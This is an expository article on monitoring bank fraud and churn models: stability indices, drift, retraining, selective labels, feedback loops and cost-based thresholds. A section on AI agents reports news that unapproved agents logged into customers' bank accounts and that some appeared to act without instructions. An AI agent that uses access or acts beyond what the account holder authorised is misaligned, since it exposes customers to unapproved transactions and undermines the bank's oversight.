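The index depends heavily on the number of cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten bands from an unchanged population, and the index still reached 0.25 in 24% of them. With 200 cases it practically never did. When the true index was 0.10, samples of 500 almost never reached 0.25 either, which they count as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That objection is weaker, because whether a shift of 0.10 justifies a new model depends on the harm it does, which the index does not measure. A retail bank with a million payments a month can ignore sampling noise in the overall index, but not in the index for a small group, such as the 50 frauds that analysts confirmed last week.

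The index is still useful as an early warning. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that lenders have to wait about a year to learn who defaults, and a stability measure gives a warning before then. They caution that two inputs can shift in ways that offset each other, leaving the average prediction unchanged, so the bank should examine each input as well as the score. They also caution that an input can shift even when the customers have not changed. If a new lender checks the whole population's credit records for a marketing campaign, everybody gains a credit enquiry, and a model that treats enquiries as a sign of risk will rate everybody as riskier.

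### An index of zero and a failing model

Suppose the model that flagged 5,795 of a million payments, 800 of them fraudulent, scores another million some months later, with every combination of inputs exactly as common as before. It gives the same scores in the same proportions, so it again flags 5,795 payments, and the index is zero for the score and for every input. But only 400 of the flagged payments are now fraudulent. The other 400 frauds have moved to kinds of payment that the model scores low, while honest customers have taken up the kinds of purchase that thieves used to make. Precision has fallen from 13.8% to 6.9%, and recall from 80% to 40%.

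An exact exchange of this sort would be a coincidence, but the index can be close to zero without one. If no honest customers replace the 400 frauds, the model flags 5,395 payments instead of 5,795, and the index with two bands, flagged and not flagged, is 0.00003. Fraud is so rare that even a complete change in how criminals operate can hardly move the distribution of all payments.

Solozobov tested this on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions, by adding artificial drift and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every change that involved the inputs. It could not detect the change in P(y|x) with P(x) held constant, because a score depends only on the inputs. A bank needs labels to detect that kind of drift.

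The opposite error is to raise an alarm when the model still performs well. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, divided the later 40% of the same file into four consecutive periods. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had shifted significantly from the training period, yet the AUC of a random forest trained on the early data never fell by more than 0.004. With tens of thousands of payments in each period, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter. A bank that retrained its model every time such a test detected a shift would be retraining almost constantly.

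### Why fraud drifts faster than churn

A fraud model changes the behaviour it predicts. When a bank blocks one method of fraud, the offenders who rely on it earn nothing and try something else, while methods that succeed spread because they make money. The relation between the model's inputs and fraud therefore tends to weaken first where the model worked best. The remaining fraud is disproportionately of the kinds the model misses, even if no offender knows how the model works.

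Customers who are thinking of leaving have no reason to hide it from a churn model. Their behaviour changes because interest rates move, a competitor makes an offer, or the bank closes a branch. Some of these changes are abrupt, and a rival's savings rate could make a churn model obsolete within weeks, but they do not favour behaviour that the model misses. The bank also causes some of the drift, for instance by raising a fee, and can anticipate that change.

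This argument from incentives is stronger than the direct evidence, since studies of the two problems measure different things over different periods.

### Late labels and measured decay

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied fraud detection when most labels arrive late. Most early research on card fraud had assumed that a model received the correct label for each payment, fraud or legitimate, straight away. In their set-up, investigators checked the 100 riskiest payments each day and labelled them at once. All other labels arrived a week later, when any payment that nobody had reported counted as legitimate. The main dataset held 21.8 million European card payments from September 2013 to January 2014, with about 304 frauds a day.

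Researchers compared two ways of retraining a random forest every day. When they trained a single forest on all the labelled payments, 56% of the daily alerts were real frauds. The figure was 70% when they trained one forest on the 700 most recently checked alerts and another on 16 days of older payments, then averaged the two scores. In the single training set, the few fresh labels had little influence among about 2.6 million older ones. The separate forest for checked alerts may also have helped because those alerts resemble the suspicious cases on which the researchers judged the system.

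Precision fell substantially in December, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute to cardholders changing their habits before Christmas. They also created an abrupt change by joining data from October 2013 to data from September 2014. Precision fell from 76% to 39% for the forest trained on a single set, and from 79% to 59% for the average of two forests. Precision rose after another such join, so a change in the data does not always make the task harder. The one-week delay was optimistic given a 120-day dispute period.

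*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how fraud models decay. The researchers, who work for Mastercard, used two of its private datasets, in which labels arrive one to six months late. They trained gradient-boosted trees on two months of data, set aside the third month, and tracked the unchanged model's performance over the next six.

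| Dataset | Share of fraud value caught, month 1 to month 6 | False alarms, month 1 to month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Card transactions | down 55.6% | up 201% |
| Card accounts | down 32.4% | up 173% |

These are relative changes, so a model that caught 60% of fraud by value in the first month would catch about 27% in the sixth after the larger fall, with three times as many false alarms. Because the model caught less fraud while raising more false alarms, moving the threshold could not have restored both figures, so its ranking must have worsened. The exact size of the fall is less certain, because the detection rate fluctuated from month to month and the two months of training data did not cover a full year's seasons. Banks that train on longer histories may see slower decay.

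Sethi and colleagues also built a second model to predict the first one's errors without waiting for labels. It signalled trouble in month 4 on both datasets, one or two months before the statistical tests they compared it with. It estimated the fall in fraud value caught at 34.1% on the transaction data, where the true figure was 55.6%, and at 51.3% on the account data, where it was 32.4%, so it would be more useful for detecting a decline than for measuring one. The second model learned from errors in month 3 and then ran from month 4, but with labels up to six months late, a bank would not yet know many of those errors.

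On the IEEE-CIS data, the supervised random forest hardly declined. Ozechi also tested an isolation forest, which uses no labels and flags payments that are easy to separate from the rest. It lost 46% of its area under the precision-recall curve between the first and last periods. The fraud rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, which explains part of the loss but is too small a change to explain most of it. An isolation forest depends on fraud remaining unusual, and it has no labels to correct it when ordinary behaviour becomes more varied. Retraining raised the scores by a few per cent but did not stop the decline. Even that gain is doubtful, because some of the retrained forests had been trained on later payments than those they scored.

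For churn, comparable figures from banks are hard to find. Mufti, Hammad and colleagues (2026), in *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification*, studied about 100,000 customers of a car-wash booking service and counted 30 days without a booking as churn. On later data, without retraining, accuracy fell from 87.6% to just above 83% and AUC from 0.94 to just above 0.91. The decline is mild compared with the Mastercard figures, but the records cover only four months, so the model cannot have been tested on data from much later. Car-wash customers are also a poor proxy for bank customers, who may stay for decades.

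### When to retrain

A bank can retrain a model on a fixed schedule or wait for an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before a new model took effect. One policy retrained at regular intervals, another retrained when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and a third used ADWIN, a statistical test that compares recent errors with older ones. These were the average accuracies after the drift began, on artificial data where guessing scores about 50%:

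| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Alternating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule beat both kinds of alarm when the change was abrupt or gradual. The error threshold often used up its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change came, and ADWIN mostly missed slow changes. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule when the data switched back and forth between two patterns, but that difference could be due to chance.

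In other runs the model was also updated after every case, and then no retraining policy made a practical difference. A bank can rarely copy this for fraud, because Dasari assumed that each label arrived immediately, and fraud labels usually arrive late. Late labels would delay the alarms and leave a scheduled retraining with older data. The model was a simple linear one, and none of the runs in the comparison used fraud data. Dasari had considered the IEEE-CIS file but rejected it because the shifts in its inputs did not consistently harm the model. In that preliminary work, ADWIN used its entire allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings, because frauds were so few that the error rate was too erratic for its test.

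Whatever model a bank uses, it will miss some of its scheduled retraining dates if it prepares one new model at a time and each takes longer than the interval between dates. A bank that plans to retrain monthly but needs six weeks to train, check and install each model will miss every other date, so it will get a new model only every two months.

### AI agents in customer accounts

Banks' inputs are now changing because some AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, log in to bank accounts. This change did not start with criminals. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 22 October, that major US banks had found unapproved agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' terms forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions.

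One bank executive told Axios that it was hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had gained access by itself. According to Mills, banks are being pushed to block the technology because it is hard to tell people from bots. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which does not rule out agents that customers invited. The Axios report relies largely on unnamed sources and does not give the number of accounts involved. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) followed a day later, but it draws on the Axios report and an interview with Mills, so it does not independently confirm the claims.

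Many fraud models rely on features of human behaviour, such as typing rhythm, time between screens, usual login time and familiar devices. A software agent acting for a customer may fill in a form instantly, at three in the morning, from a data centre, which looks like a hijacked account to a model trained on people.

Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's million monthly logins looked automated, and 900 of those were by criminals. A rule that blocked automated-looking logins was right 90% of the time. If 9,000 customers then start logging in through software agents instead of doing it themselves, the same rule is right only 9% of the time, even though the number of criminal logins hasn't changed. The share of logins that look automated has risen tenfold, but the stability index for that feature is only about 0.02, far below the customary cut-off for drift.

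But retraining on the new logins teaches the model that automated behaviour is usually harmless, so it gives lower scores to criminals' software as well. Labels also become uncertain. An agent might use a password the customer shared to make a purchase the customer did not approve. Two analysts could reasonably label that case differently, and the relation between inputs and labels in the training data would then depend on who labelled the cases.

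Software agents that act for customers could also make churn models go out of date. An agent that checks the balance every morning can make a customer who has lost interest in the bank look engaged. If agents start to move savings to whichever bank offers the highest rate, a large balance, which used to suggest loyalty, may become a sign that the customer is about to leave. There is little evidence yet for either effect.

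Most banks allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see account information but not move money. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have had this kind of access for some time. A separate channel for agents would help the models as well as security, because the bank could record whether a person or a program was acting instead of guessing from behaviour. It would not help with agents that keep using the customer's own login.

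### Recalibrating, retraining and falling back

The mildest response is recalibration, which keeps the model's ranking and corrects the probabilities. If only the outcome rate has changed, from p₀ to p₁, the bank can convert an old score s into a new probability q by

q/(1 − q) = s/(1 − s) × [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)].

When fraud doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a score of 3% is corrected to 5.8%. The correction is quick and easy to explain, but it needs an estimate of the new fraud rate, which is uncertain because labels arrive late. It also cannot fix a model that ranks cases poorly. A bank that keeps adjusting the threshold so that analysts receive the same number of alerts may not notice that the alerts contain less and less fraud.

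Retraining can repair the ranking, because the model learns the new relation from recent cases. But if the bank counts recent frauds as legitimate because nobody has reported them yet, it trains the model to miss the pattern that made retraining necessary. The bank also has no reliable labels for payments it declined. Dropping old data is also risky, because a type of fraud that disappeared may return.

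Retraining a model can also change the explanations for its scores. Ozechi replaced the five inputs that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the score moved. Replacing the inputs chosen by the old isolation forest's explanations still moved the retrained forests' scores, but consistently less than replacing those chosen by new explanations. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) found on simulated card data that monthly retraining made the explanations for fraud cases change more over time, from 0.057 to 0.074 on a scale where zero means no change. If a customer disputes a decision from March, the bank needs the explanation from the model that was running then.

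The greatest danger in retraining is deploying a model that nobody has validated. A retrained model is a new model, even if the code and settings are the same. A broken field or a batch of wrong labels in the recent data distorts its scores. Its scores may also be on a different scale from the old model's. If the old model placed 0.6% of payments above the threshold and the new one places 2% there, alerts rise from about 6,000 to 20,000 per million payments. This can happen even if the new model ranks payments better. Automatic nightly retraining makes such mistakes more likely, because each new model goes live before the labels needed to judge it are available.

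However, the old model keeps deteriorating while its replacement is being validated. Solozobov notes that strict quality checks at financial institutions delay deployment, on top of the wait for labels. A bank can shorten the delay by choosing the tests in advance. It can require every new model to beat the current one on an out-of-time test, limit how much the number of alerts may change, and keep the previous model ready to restore. These measures are consistent with supervisors' expectations for monitoring.

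A bank can run a rival model alongside its current one and compare their scores. The rival scores live payments but cannot block them, so its mistakes don't affect customers. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors. Growing disagreement between the two models is a warning that doesn't require labels. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the current model still works, because two models trained on the same history can become wrong together, and the bank can't detect this from their scores until outcomes arrive. Running both models also costs money and delays the benefit if the rival turns out to be better.

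Rules are the fastest fallback, and a bank needs some in reserve in case a data feed fails or the model becomes unusable. Morgan Stanley's block on third-party agents is such a rule, and it excludes a customer's budgeting agent along with dangerous ones. Rules also drift, and they are usually monitored less than models. A rule written for one week's attack may still be declining legitimate payments two years later unless it has an owner and an expiry date.

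## Outcomes the bank never sees

When a bank declines a payment, no chargeback can follow, so the bank does not learn whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer. Labels are selective when a decision determines which outcomes are observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use bail as an example in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests. If only some patients get a definitive test after an initial one, the initial test's accuracy measured on those patients may not hold for the rest.

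When a bank declines a payment, it does not see whether the payment would have proved fraudulent. If it closes an account on suspicion and records it as fraudulent, the label is a guess. When a customer stays after a retention offer, the bank does not see whether they would have left without it.

### Missing, late and wrong labels

The bank can wait for a late label, but a declined payment will never produce a chargeback. A wrong label is a different problem because it misstates an outcome that did occur. For example, a customer may overlook a small theft, so the bank records the payment as legitimate. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) models this one-sided error by treating confirmed frauds as certain and allowing that a "clean" case may be a fraud nobody found. A closer look at the records could correct such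 a label. The records can't show whether a declined payment was fraudulent, so the bank has to ask the customer.

Late labels and selective labels can also distort measured precision in opposite directions. While frauds remain unreported, correct flags look like false alarms, so precision looks too low. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a payment-fraud attack in which the number of flagged users kept growing after the last confirmed case, and attributes this to incomplete labelling. If a bank instead records every block as a fraud, precision looks too high.

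### How a flag becomes a label

The model in the first section flagged 5,795 of a million payments, caught 800 frauds and missed 200. Suppose the bank declines every flagged payment and records it as fraud. Chargebacks later reveal the 200 missed frauds, so the records list 5,995 payments as fraud, although 4,995 of them came from honest customers.

| | True figure | Figure in the bank's records |
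|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 1,000 | 5,995 |
| Precision | 13.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 96.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 0% |

The next model trains on these records, in which 83% of the payments labeled as fraud are honest. Its test labels come from the same records, so it scores well whenever it agrees with the old model. It flags more honest customers of the same kind, the bank declines their payments, and those payments enter the next training set labeled as fraud. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which training or validation data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions.

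Retraining corrects missed frauds but not false alarms. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study of payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, points out that missed fraud shows up among settled payments. A wrongly blocked payment never goes through, so its outcome can't be observed. The data for training each new model therefore contain evidence for blocking more payments but hardly any for blocking fewer.

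In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of training fraud models on labels that depend on earlier models' decisions. They used more than 500,000 online account applications to a large retail bank, about 1% of them fraudulent, and built four models in succession, moving forward a month each time. For each later model, they labelled as fraud every application that earlier models had flagged, plus the frauds those models had missed. Each model's threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 5% on the validation data, but on the real labels the rate was much higher, and it roughly tripled between the first model and the last.

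Simple arithmetic gives a similar rise. Honest applicants whom the previous model flagged now count as frauds, so flagging them again doesn't add to the false alarms that the bank limits to 5%. If each model flags all of these applicants and 5% of the remaining honest ones, the true false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.8%, 14.3% and then 18.5% over four models, while the bank measures 5% each time.

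Pombal and colleagues also found that the false-alarm rates of older and younger applicants diverged. Separate thresholds for the two groups did not reliably prevent this, because the bank would set those thresholds using the same faulty labels. The "real" labels in the experiment were the bank's own records, which are presumably incomplete too, since a working bank rejects some applications.

A bank can avoid the false labels by leaving declined payments out of the training data, but the new model then has too few examples of fraud to learn from. The abstract of a talk from the payments company Stripe, published by PyData, warns that new models would "forget" how to detect the fraud that the old ones blocked. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's system, Manapat describes a model retrained after a year with the same features and algorithm.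 It did much worse in validation and then in production. Manapat accepts that criminals adapt but does not think this explains such a large drop. The old model had blocked the frauds it detected, so they were missing from the new model's training data. A bank could easily mistake the decline for drift.

In churn prediction, acting on good predictions tends to make the next model worse. Suppose customers whose balance has halved are likely to leave, the bank makes all of them an offer, and most stay. The next model, trained on these outcomes, gives such customers low churn scores, so they get no offer and leave. To avoid this, the bank needs to run a controlled trial in which a comparison group gets no offers.

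### When complaints and checks break the loop

The loop runs only if the bank's action prevents the outcome from appearing, the bank stores the flag as a label instead of marking the outcome as unknown, and it tests new models on the same labels. A bank that trained on flags but tested on independently checked cases would at least see its false alarms.

The bank corrects some of the labels when customers complain. A customer whose card fails may call, prove who they are and get the record changed. But many people pay with another card instead. If customers complain about 30% of the false alarms in the example, the bank corrects about 1,500 labels, and the recorded precision is still 74% when the true figure is 14%. The correction also has to reach the table used to train the next model, which may belong to a different department from the one that took the call.

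An analyst's check breaks the feedback loop if it adds new information, for example from a call to the cardholder. An analyst who sees only the model's score and the fields used to calculate it can do little more than repeat the model's prediction.

Even good checks label only a selected sample of payments. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection: a Realistic Modeling and a Novel Learning Strategy*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) studied the same setting as in their 2015 paper, using more than 75 million online card payments. The card issuer authorised payments before the model scored them, and again only the riskiest cases were labelled promptly, this time by investigators who called the cardholders.

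In the 2014–15 data, 73% of the alerts from a random forest trained only on checked cards were frauds, compared with 57% for a forest trained only on older payments. Over all payments, the forest trained on older payments did better, with an AUC of 0.94 compared with 0.87. A model trained on suspicious cases can learn to rank those cases well but still rank the rest poorly.

### Corrections that rely on assumptions

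The usual correction for a biased sample is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this to the checked cards, precision fell from 73% to 68% in the 2014–15 data and from 73% to 59% in the 2013 data. They explain that the payments most likely to be fraud received the smallest weights because they were also the most likely to be checked. The weighted test used a different type of random forest, which may account for part of the fall. Weighting worked in a control run, where the researchers drew the labelled cases at random from payments above €500. Selection there depended on the amount, which was an input to the model, and not on suspected fraud.

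If a fixed threshold blocks every high-scoring payment, weighting can't correct for the missing outcomes, because the bank observes none for payments in that range. It has to extrapolate from the payments it approved. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose filling in the missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision, which helps only if those decisions are correct.

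Lenders also never see how the loans they decline would have turned out, and they call estimating those outcomes reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those default. It concludes that the data do not determine the right correction for the declined applicants. It also cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with reject inference methods could raise accuracy while recall collapsed.

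Newer work on payments relies on different assumptions. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for blocking payments on eBay, using 2.06 million approved payments with fraud labels and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. A language model wrote the rule that rewarded the policy. For blocked payments, the rule rewarded blocking when the newest fraud model gave a high score. Over four later months, with the policy set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55.2% of the value it blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50.4% when the same method was trained only on approved payments.

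That gain is useful, but it does not show that the policy classifies blocked payments correctly, because the test labels were chargebacks, which can only follow payments that went through. The policy also learned to match another model's scores, which is close to the loop described above. Qu and colleagues warn against treating these rewards as true labels.

Tan and colleagues assume that payments just above the blocking threshold resemble those just below it. Their system rates each payment from 1 to 5 and blocks those rated 4 or higher. They use settled payments rated 3 to judge which payments rated 4 to unblock. Because they replayed past payments, they could compare their estimates with true outcomes that a live system would not have. The assumption is reasonable near the threshold but much less useful for payments rated 5, where a model's most confident mistakes would be.

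### Releasing some flagged payments at random

A bank can replace these assumptions with evidence by approving a small random share of the payments it would otherwise decline. If payment i has a known chance πᵢ of release, the estimate is

false alarms ≈ Σ 1/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the released payments that prove legitimate. Suppose the model flags 1,000 payments, the bank releases 50 at random, and 40 turn out to be legitimate. Each had a chance of 1 in 20, so each stands for 20 flagged payments, and the estimate is 40 × 20 = 800 false alarms. The model's precision is about 20%.

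The estimate is rough because only 50 payments were released. The standard error of the 80% share is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 690 to 910 false alarms. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 670 to 890. Releasing 200 payments would halve the margin of error.

The ten released frauds represent 200, so the bank can also measure recall. If it later learns of 50 frauds among the approved payments, the model caught about 200 of 250, or 80%. According to Manapat, Stripe used the same weights in training, so a payment with a 1 in 20 chance of release counted 20 times. The bank can also use one set of released payments to compare any number of new models and thresholds.

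Manapat recommends releasing a smaller share of payments as the score rises. In the talk's example, Stripe blocks payments that score above 50 out of 100, but releases 30% of those that score 55 and 20% of those that score 65. More of the released payments then score near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and fewer are almost certainly fraudulent. But if the bank releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one it releases carries a weight of 10,000. Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

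The method also needs independent cases. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so the bank should release or block the whole session as one case. The bank must also choose at random which cases to release. If analysts pick the flagged payments that look harmless, the weights will be invalid and the false-alarm estimate will be too high.

### Letting fraud through on purpose

Ten of the 50 released payments in the example were frauds that the bank had flagged and could have stopped. By comparison, the bank unknowingly turns away about 800 honest payments in every 1,000 it flags. That comparison favours releasing some flagged payments, but it would not persuade a customer who lost money so that the bank could take a measurement, so the bank needs to limit the harm.

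With a cap of €100 per payment, the ten frauds could cost at most €1,000. The estimate would then not cover larger payments, because none of them could be released. Manapat suggests a monthly budget for deliberate fraud losses, such as $10,000, which limits the total without excluding any payment outright.

The bank can also promise to refund in full every fraudulent payment it releases. This protects the customer's money but not their time, and the criminal keeps the proceeds. The promise works less well for scams in which the customer authorises the payment, because some victims never report them.

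Extra proof of identity can prevent many of the losses. If a customer enters a one-time code sent to their registered phone, the payment was probably theirs, and the bank gets a label at little risk. But the victim of an authorised scam can also enter the code. Thieves and some honest customers give up when asked for one, so the bank can't tell whether an abandoned payment was fraudulent.

Checks also take analysts' time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to examine payments that are probably genuine, because each one displaces a riskier case. In insurance, however, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud can keep a model from learning the true pattern. It proposes selecting claims at random, with a higher chance of selection for those more likely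 to be fraudulent.

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated random checks on public datasets to see when they would justify acting without an analyst. On the IEEE-CIS payments, checking 10% of cases left analysts with 23.2% of all payments to review. Checking 5% raised that to 27.0%, because the evidence supported less automation, and checking 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the checks themselves added work. Deng also proves that random checks of past cases cannot establish the current error rate without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. Because labels arrive late, the same records are otherwise compatible with a current error rate of zero or of 100%.

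Deng allowed automatic blocking only if the checks showed that at most 5% of blocked cases were legitimate. Establishing this with 95% confidence requires 59 random checks that all find fraud, even for a single threshold and with no allowance for change. The simulated checks met the standard on a set of Bitcoin transactions but never on the IEEE-CIS payments or the European card file. The card file had only 211 frauds in the test period, and the checks sampled about a fifth of cases, so the failure there was probably due more to scarce evidence than to a poor model.

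## Thresholds and the cost of a false alarm

Even with perfect labels, a bank would have to decide how likely fraud must be before it stops a payment. That threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is to take the action with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome.

### The cost-minimising threshold

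Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_FN the cost of missing a fraud (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank stops the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_FP. If it lets the payment through, its expected cost is pC_FN. Stopping is cheaper when (1 − p)C_FP < pC_FN, which rearranges to

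p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed fraud costs the bank €500 and a false alarm costs it €20, the threshold above which stopping a payment costs less than letting it through is a 20/520, or 3.8%, chance of fraud. Stopping a payment with a 10% chance of fraud costs €18 on average (0.9 × €20), while letting it through costs €50 (0.1 × €500). Among payments exactly at the threshold, the bank stops 25 honest customers for each fraud, because 25 false alarms cost as much as one missed fraud.

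The threshold should also vary with the amount of the payment. If a missed fraud costs the amount stolen and a false alarm always costs €20, the threshold is 3.2% for a €600 phone and 50% for a €20 purchase. A bank that uses one threshold for all amounts tends to stop too many small payments and too few large ones.

The calculation so far counts only the bank's costs. Suppose each false alarm also does €100 of harm to the customer, who may miss a train or spend an hour on the phone. The threshold then rises to 120/620, or 19.4%. The payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent should now go through, because stopping it does €108 of harm on average. So should every other payment whose chance of fraud is between 3.8% and 19.4%. Stopping these payments saves the bank money, but customers lose more than the bank gains.

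### Whether banks flag too many people

The gap between the two thresholds is the basis of an argument that a bank minimising its own costs flags too many people. It has four premises:

1. The bank sets its threshold to minimise its own expected cost.
2. A false alarm harms the customer, and the bank bears little of that harm.
3. The bank bears most of the harm from a missed fraud.
4. The threshold should minimise the harm to everyone affected.

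The second and third premises matter only in combination. Write F and M for the bank's own costs from a false alarm and a missed fraud, and f and m for the harm each does to other people. The bank's threshold is too low exactly when

f/F > m/M.

In the example, f/F is 100/20, or 5. The argument therefore fails if a missed fraud causes more than €2,500 of harm to other people, on top of the €500 it costs the bank.

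One reply is that false alarms hurt banks too, because annoyed customers leave. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) reports that clients of fraud-detection firms typically cap the false-alarm rate, at 5% in its example, partly for this reason. ABA Banking Journal (2020) cites an industry figure that monthly spending on a card falls by 15% after two or more false declines, though cards that banks often decline may differ in other ways. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5971869*, a Lloyds customer of about ten years complained in July 2025 that regular declines had eroded his confidence in the bank. He had accounts elsewhere, so he could easily have moved his spending.

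Wrongly stopped customers would have to leave very often to close the gap. If one in 50 leaves, and each was worth €1,000 to the bank, a false alarm costs the bank €40 and its threshold rises to 7.4%. One in ten would have to leave for the threshold to reach 19.4%. Missed fraud also drives customers away. Kanuri's research on 422,953 customers of a major US bank, as described by Mendoza College of Business, found that fraud victims lose trust and close their accounts when the bank cannot tell them who was responsible.

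Another reply is that if the bank has to refund victims, its low threshold reflects a real loss. Britain has tested this with authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim authorises the payment. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The regulator's own figure is 88% (PSR, 2026), but Frontier Economics explains that it leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible.

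Refund liability supports the third premise, because making banks pay for missed fraud but not for false alarms gives them a reason to flag more people. In 2023, firms outside an earlier voluntary code refunded only 17% of scam losses, excluding TSB, which guaranteed refunds. A bank that refunds 17% of a €500 loss pays €85, so its threshold is 20/105, or 19.0%. That is almost the same as the threshold that counts everyone's harm, because the bank ignores similar proportions of the harm from both mistakes. The threshold falls to 7.4% if the bank has to refund half the loss, and to 3.8% if it has to refund all of it.

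The last reply is that fraud harms victims even when they get their money back. Frontier Economics cites a survey in which 85% of scam victims reported long-term effects. It uses the survey's results to estimate that 34,800 fewer scams a year would spare about 7,300 people anxiety or depression. Whether the harm exceeds €2,500 per case is a matter of judgement. It seems unlikely to do so when a bank refunds a €500 card theft within days, but quite possibly does when a scam leaves the victim depressed.

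The argument is therefore most convincing for ordinary card payments with full refunds. It may be wrong for payments outside the refund rules, such as British payments to crypto exchanges. The bank bears little of the loss on these payments, so it could easily flag too few if it looked only at its own costs.

### Evidence on wrongly declined payments

Frontier Economics' British evaluation found that firms had added warnings, holds and freezes, and one firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". But the firms supplied no comparable data on false-alarm rates or on how many legitimate payments they had delayed. The evaluation's estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year sets a £73 million fall in scam losses against firms' extra costs, but doesn't include a value for customers' delayed payments. The ombudsman received relatively few complaints about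 delays, but customers often don't bother to complain when a payment goes through an hour late.

An older study gives actual counts. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, compared a new model with the system then in use at the Spanish bank BBVA. Software generated features from each card's history, such as its average payment and usual hour of purchase, and a random forest learned from them. These were the results on 1.852 million transactions:

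| System | False alarms | Missed frauds | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| New model, threshold set for 89% recall | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| New model, scores weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

The new model cut false alarms by 81% with the first threshold but cost the bank more, because the frauds it missed were larger. Wedge and colleagues then multiplied each score by the payment's amount and chose a new threshold. This version cut false alarms by 54% and saved about €190,000 compared with BBVA's system.

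The estimated cost of a false alarm included only lost fees, assuming that half of the wrongly declined purchases would never go through on the card and that the bank would lose 1.75% of their value. That comes to about €1.10 for each of the existing system's false alarms, with nothing for the customer's trouble. Weighting by amount saved the bank €423,217 compared with the first threshold but caused 79,662 more false alarms, a saving of €5.31 for each extra one. If a false alarm does a customer more than about €5 of harm, the first threshold was better overall, unless the 518 additional frauds it missed did a lot of harm beyond the money stolen. A declined purchase could easily do that much harm in lost time and embarrassment.

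The test used only cards that had fraud on them at some point, so its rates do not apply to cards in general. Wedge and colleagues also do not describe testing the model on a later period, and they had not yet tried it on live payments.

Estimates of how many people experience a false decline vary widely. Wedge and colleagues quote about one in six customers a year. Marchini (2018) put it at one in 15 consumers in 2017, in *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, a report from the consultancy Javelin.

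### Calibration

The threshold formula works only if the score is a reliable probability. A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive a score of s, the share that prove fraudulent is s:

P(y = 1 | score = s) = s.

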